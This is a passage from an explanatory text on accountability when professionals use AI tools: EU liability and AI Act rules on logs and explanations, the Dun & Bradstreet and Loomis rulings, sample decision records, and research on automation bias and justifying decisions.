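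One missed bleed would not prove that a detector was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and nobody is entitled to expect a detector with a stated sensitivity of 90% to find every bleed. A patient would have a better case if the supplier had claimed 90% and the version in use found only 70%, or if the instructions did not mention a type of bleed that the software usually missed. A hospital's own figures on the detector's performance could therefore be important evidence. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control.

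The directive would weaken a clause like HeartWise's. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, or reduce that liability by showing that a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective detector clears a scan and a careless radiologist then misses the bleed, the patient can claim her full loss from the manufacturer.

That does not protect the radiologist, because the directive leaves national malpractice law unchanged. The patient may sue the radiologist or the hospital instead, and a manufacturer that pays compensation may try to recover part of it from them. The directive also covers only death, personal injury and some damage to property and data, not purely financial loss. A family that loses its housing benefit because of a faulty score could not use it to recover their losses, and neither could a client who loses a case because of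 invented citations.

Many detectors will also stay under the old rules for years, because hospitals bought them before the date. An update that substantially changes such a product may bring it under the new rules. Hospitals buying now should find out which rules will apply and look for any clause that makes them repay the supplier's losses. Such a clause can't stop the patient from suing the manufacturer, but it may still decide whether the hospital or the supplier finally pays.

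## Recording the decision and explaining it to the person affected

If the man with sudden weakness comes to harm, his lawyers, the hospital and the manufacturer will want to know what the radiologist thought before she saw the flag. Months later she may not remember, and knowing how a case ended tends to change what people think they believed. A few lines written that night would settle the question and would also help a colleague on the next shift spot a mistake in time. A caseworker needs similar notes when a household asks why its money has been cut.

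### What to write down

A good record lets a competent stranger reconstruct the decision. Software can supply most of the facts about the system, but the professional has to write the rest.

| What to record | Why a later reader needs it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its version | Error rates apply to one version only | Software |
| The inputs it had, and any that were missing | A wrong input may explain a wrong output | Software, plus any gaps the professional knows of |
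| Its output, and its confidence if it gives one | The same case may get a different result after an update | Software |
| The professional's own view, and when she formed it | A view formed before she saw the output is separate evidence | Professional, with an automatic time stamp |
| What she checked, and what she could not | The next person knows where to look | Professional |
| Her reason for following or overriding the output | Others can judge the reason, and not just the result | Professional |
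| Who can correct the decision, and how | A mistake can still be put right | Professional |

Many forms require a reason only when someone overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier. If staff see the recommendation before they decide, the form should require a reason whether they accept or override it.

For the man with sudden weakness, the radiologist might write:

> 14 March, 02:16. The patient is a 58-year-old man who has had right-sided weakness since about 00:45. I read his head CT at 02:04, before opening the software's result, and saw no bleed. The bleed detector (version 4.2) flagged slice 17 but gave no confidence figure. It processed every slice but had no history or earlier scans. Slice 17 has a 4 mm bright spot. His 2024 scan shows the same spot at the same size, so I think it is calcium. I can't tell whether the software reacted to anything else. Dr B read the scan at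 02:12 without knowing either result and saw no bleed. I overrode the flag and phoned the stroke team at 02:14. The neuroradiologist will review this at 08:00 and can amend it.

Professionals usually write only "AI output reviewed". A radiologist could write that whether she compared the two scans or just glanced at the software's flag and closed it. The entry also doesn't show whether she agreed with the software. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight can shrink to "a procedural checkpoint" like this, with accountability in name only.

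A benefits entry needs the same elements, but it should also separate the reason for opening the file from the reason for the decision:

> At 11:40 on 9 June, I decided to reduce the housing support payment on the claim ending 417 to match the tenant's new rent. I had read the file at 11:05 with the risk score hidden. The rent on file, £640 a month, dates from 2024. The new tenancy agreement shows £560 from 1 April, and the landlord confirmed this by phone. I could not establish whether the tenant's brother still lives there, so I changed nothing for that reason. Release 7 of the risk model, run on 8 June with the old rent, rated the claim "high risk" without giving reasons. In our last sample, one in three high-risk claims had a wrong payment. I opened the file today because of the score, but I did not use it as evidence. The tenant has one month to ask for a reconsideration, which another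 officer will decide.

"Risk score considered alongside all other evidence" is no more informative than "AI output reviewed", because it would fit every file in the office. Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits, who studied Danish caseworkers' use of algorithmic risk assessments of newly unemployed people, point out that caseworkers must be able to explain their reasoning, while the algorithms they use give priority to the output. A caseworker who has only a score has nothing to record as the reason for the decision.

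### The logs that the system keeps

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as a bleed detector or a benefits score, have more freedom to decide what the log contains.

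Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one does not apply yet.

Six months is short for a hospital because a patient in England generally has three years to sue, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could lose its proof of what the software showed. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital may not control the logs, so the purchase contract should give it access to them. Even a complete log would show only that a radiologist opened slice 17 at 02:09, not how she interpreted it.

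### What people in Europe can ask to know

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The system must be on the Act's list, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A household in a member state could probably use this right if its housing support fell after a risk score. The patient with the flagged scan could not, because a bleed detector is high-risk as a medical device and is not on the list.

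It isn't clear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation. According to the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which was written before this year's amendments, the right was due to start on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the rules on those systems now start later.

AlgoSoc argues in a commentary that the article may have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains a similar right. The Act's right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It should still matter when a caseworker uses a score but makes the decision herself, because the data protection right mainly covers automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed that gap by treating some scores as decisions. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under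 AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

The leading ruling on the data protection right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that explaining further would reveal a trade secret. But the information it sent her showed that she had very good credit.

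An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. The agency must still give an explanation, however complex the calculation is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

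The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to information if it would expose a trade secret. The agency must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This compromise is sensible, but it means the person often can't check whether the explanation is true. The woman in this case had reason to check, because the first explanation she received did not fit the decision.

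### A sentence and a secret score

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced a similar problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

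Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score when the supplier, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court replied that he could at least check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him. The court added that he could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. Checking the inputs protects a defendant against a mistaken arrest count, but it does not help if the count is right and the tool gives it too much weight.

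Besides requiring independent reasons for the sentence, the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it, but not as the deciding factor, when they ask whether the person can safely remain in the community. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the supplier keeps its method secret;
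- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its makers intended it for the prison and probation service, not for sentencing.

Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the COMPAS score. The judge may have been right, but nobody could test his statement, since he made it after he had seen the score and passed sentence. A provisional sentence written before he saw the score would have been much better evidence.

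Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant, so that an appeal court and the public could follow the reasoning. She also admitted that her court had struggled to understand COMPAS. The judges repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Her requirement is the right one, but a trial judge can't meet it unless somebody supplies the tool's error rates.

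### What to say when nobody knows the system's reasons

A professional who doesn't know why a system produced its output can still give a truthful explanation, because she knows her own reasons. The caseworker could tell the tenant:

> Your claim was marked for checking because of a computer score. The score does not come with reasons, so I can't tell you why your claim was marked. About two in three marked claims turn out to have no mistake. I reduced your payment because your new tenancy agreement shows a lower rent from April. If the rent were still £640, I would not have changed the payment. If the agreement is wrong or out of date, you can send me the right one or ask for another officer to look at the decision.

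She should not guess at the system's reasons. Saying "The computer noticed that your rent had changed" would be false, because the model had only the old rent. If the score comes with a list of factors, she can say that the supplier lists them, but she should not promise that they explain this result, since they may not show the system's real basis.

Sometimes she can find out more by testing. If the agency can rerun the model with only the rent corrected, and the result drops from high to low risk, she can tell the tenant that the old figure made the difference. This is close to what the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But two facts may each make no difference alone and still change the result together, so if correcting the rent doesn't change the result, she can say only that this one change made no difference.

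The radiologist can tell her patient just as plainly that software marked a spot on his scan, that two radiologists looked and saw no bleeding, and that the same spot was there in 2024. She can also say that she doesn't know for certain what the software reacted to. If he asks whether the software could have been right, she should say that it was possible but unlikely, and that she asked a colleague to look because of that possibility.

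The explanation is hardest to give when the score decided the matter. An official would then have to write, "We stopped your payments because of a score, and we don't know the reasons for it." An official who is reluctant to sign such a letter should reconsider the decision before sending one.

### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

Researchers have hoped since the 1990s that people would check automation more carefully if they had to answer for their decisions. In a study of 80 students on simulated flights, reported by Skitka in *Automation*, those with a computer missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to report and followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Those with only the gauges missed an average of 0.2 of the six unreported events. The students with the computer still did better over all 100 events.

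In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than people who did not. Much of the later advice to make people justify their decisions comes from this experiment.

The result did not clearly hold for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found that pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's request may add little, and the same could be true of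 doctors.

Later experiments have mostly used rewards or pressure, which are not quite the same as having to explain a decision. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that performance pressure improved people's decisions with AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments, people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less, override it more and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing accountability for AI errors more directly but is due to run until December 2027.

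Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that people may choose whatever they expect a third party to prefer. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score knows that the score will be in the file if the defendant reoffends, so following it is safer for the judge. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know.

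That last condition raises the question of whether professionals should answer for the outcome or the process. A radiologist who answers for outcomes is held responsible for a missed bleed, however carefully she read the scan. If she answers for the process, her supervisor asks whether she read the scan first, looked at the marked slice and sought a second opinion. Early laboratory research generally favoured process accountability, because fear of a bad outcome can make people defensive.

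A forecasting tournament reported by Welton Chang and colleagues in 2017 complicated this view. More than a thousand people made forecasts over ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew with time. But those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

The forecasters learned fairly soon whether they had been right. A radiology department can often find out within days, so it should review outcomes as well as methods, judging outcomes across many scans rather than from one unlucky case. Child-protection workers may wait two years for an outcome, so it is fairer, and probably more useful, to judge them mainly by how they reached their decision.

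### Answering to colleagues

The best-informed readers of a recorded decision are usually colleagues. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on field studies of British breast cancer services to describe how staff make their decisions understandable to one another. In screening, two radiologists assessed each woman's images and wrote on the same form. On one form, the first radiologist wrote only "new", and the second added that the change was probably related to hormone treatment. These notes were enough for a colleague who knew what to look for.

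Treatment meetings worked in a similar way but with more people. The doctor responsible for the patient gave a short history, a radiologist showed the images, and a pathologist reported on the tissue. Nurses and administrators added details or corrected errors. The doctor filled in the record during the discussion, so the people who had supplied the findings could question the decision as he wrote it down.

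Software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms gave no reasons, so radiologists had to supply their own explanations for the marks. One dismissed a row of marks as "innocent things", and another recognised a fault that often appeared along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues found that radiologists gradually built up a private history of how the software behaved, which was likely to be partial and inaccurate. They recommend sharing such observations. A department that kept a shared list of marks judged false could also count them and check whether those along the edge really are harmless.

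These observations of people at work, partly with older technology, show why a record needs to suit its readers, though not that accountability to colleagues made diagnoses more accurate. Procter and colleagues recall Harold Garfinkel's study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, whose files seemed to lack important information. Staff who knew the clinic, its patients and its procedures could read them easily. A patient, a judge or next year's caseworker doesn't have that knowledge, so the note "new", which works well between two radiologists, is a poor explanation for anyone else.

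### Time, defensive notes and lawsuits

The most common objection to keeping these records is lack of time, but a caseworker can limit full entries to decisions that reduce or stop a payment. If she makes four of those a day, at two minutes an entry, the writing takes eight minutes. Writing an entry for each of the 80 files she handles in a seven-hour day would take more than a third of it.

The radiologist could write a reason only when she and the detector disagree. At the accuracy assumed for the illustrative hospital, they would disagree on about 1,416 of 10,000 scans. At a minute per entry, she would spend about 24 hours writing reasons, instead of 167 hours if she wrote one for every scan. When they agree, the report already contains her own time-stamped reading. The time stamp also makes it harder for her to avoid writing a reason by switching to the software's answer, because the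 record would show the change.

A second objection is that staff will write to protect themselves, or let software write for them. Long defensive notes make it hard to find the fact that decided the case. Automatic notes may be worse, since a language model can produce a fluent reason for following or dismissing a flag, whatever the radiologist was thinking. The software should fill in the version, inputs, output and times, and leave the reason for the radiologist to write. A supervisor can compare a sample of entries with the logs to check for problems more serious than bad writing, such as an entry that describes the 2024 scan when the log shows that nobody opened it.

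Professionals also worry that an honest record will help someone sue them, and sometimes it will. If a radiologist writes that she dismissed a flag without opening the marked slice, the note would hurt her in court, and the patient would be entitled to use it. But leaving the note out may not protect her, because the hospital's system may still have a record of the flag. A jury would then see a correct warning and no sign that she had considered it.

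The record can also be a professional's best defence. Mock jurors were much less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and a real radiologist would prove that she had done so with a time stamp. Recording a doubt is riskier if she did nothing about it, but "I was unsure, so I asked Dr B to read it" describes good practice. If she learns more later, she should add a dated note and leave the original unchanged, because a record altered after a bad outcome is worth very little, even to her.

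Hospitals can reduce the fear of lawsuits by keeping the discussion of errors separate from the patient's file. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects many analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits. It does not protect the medical record, so the patient can still find out what happened.
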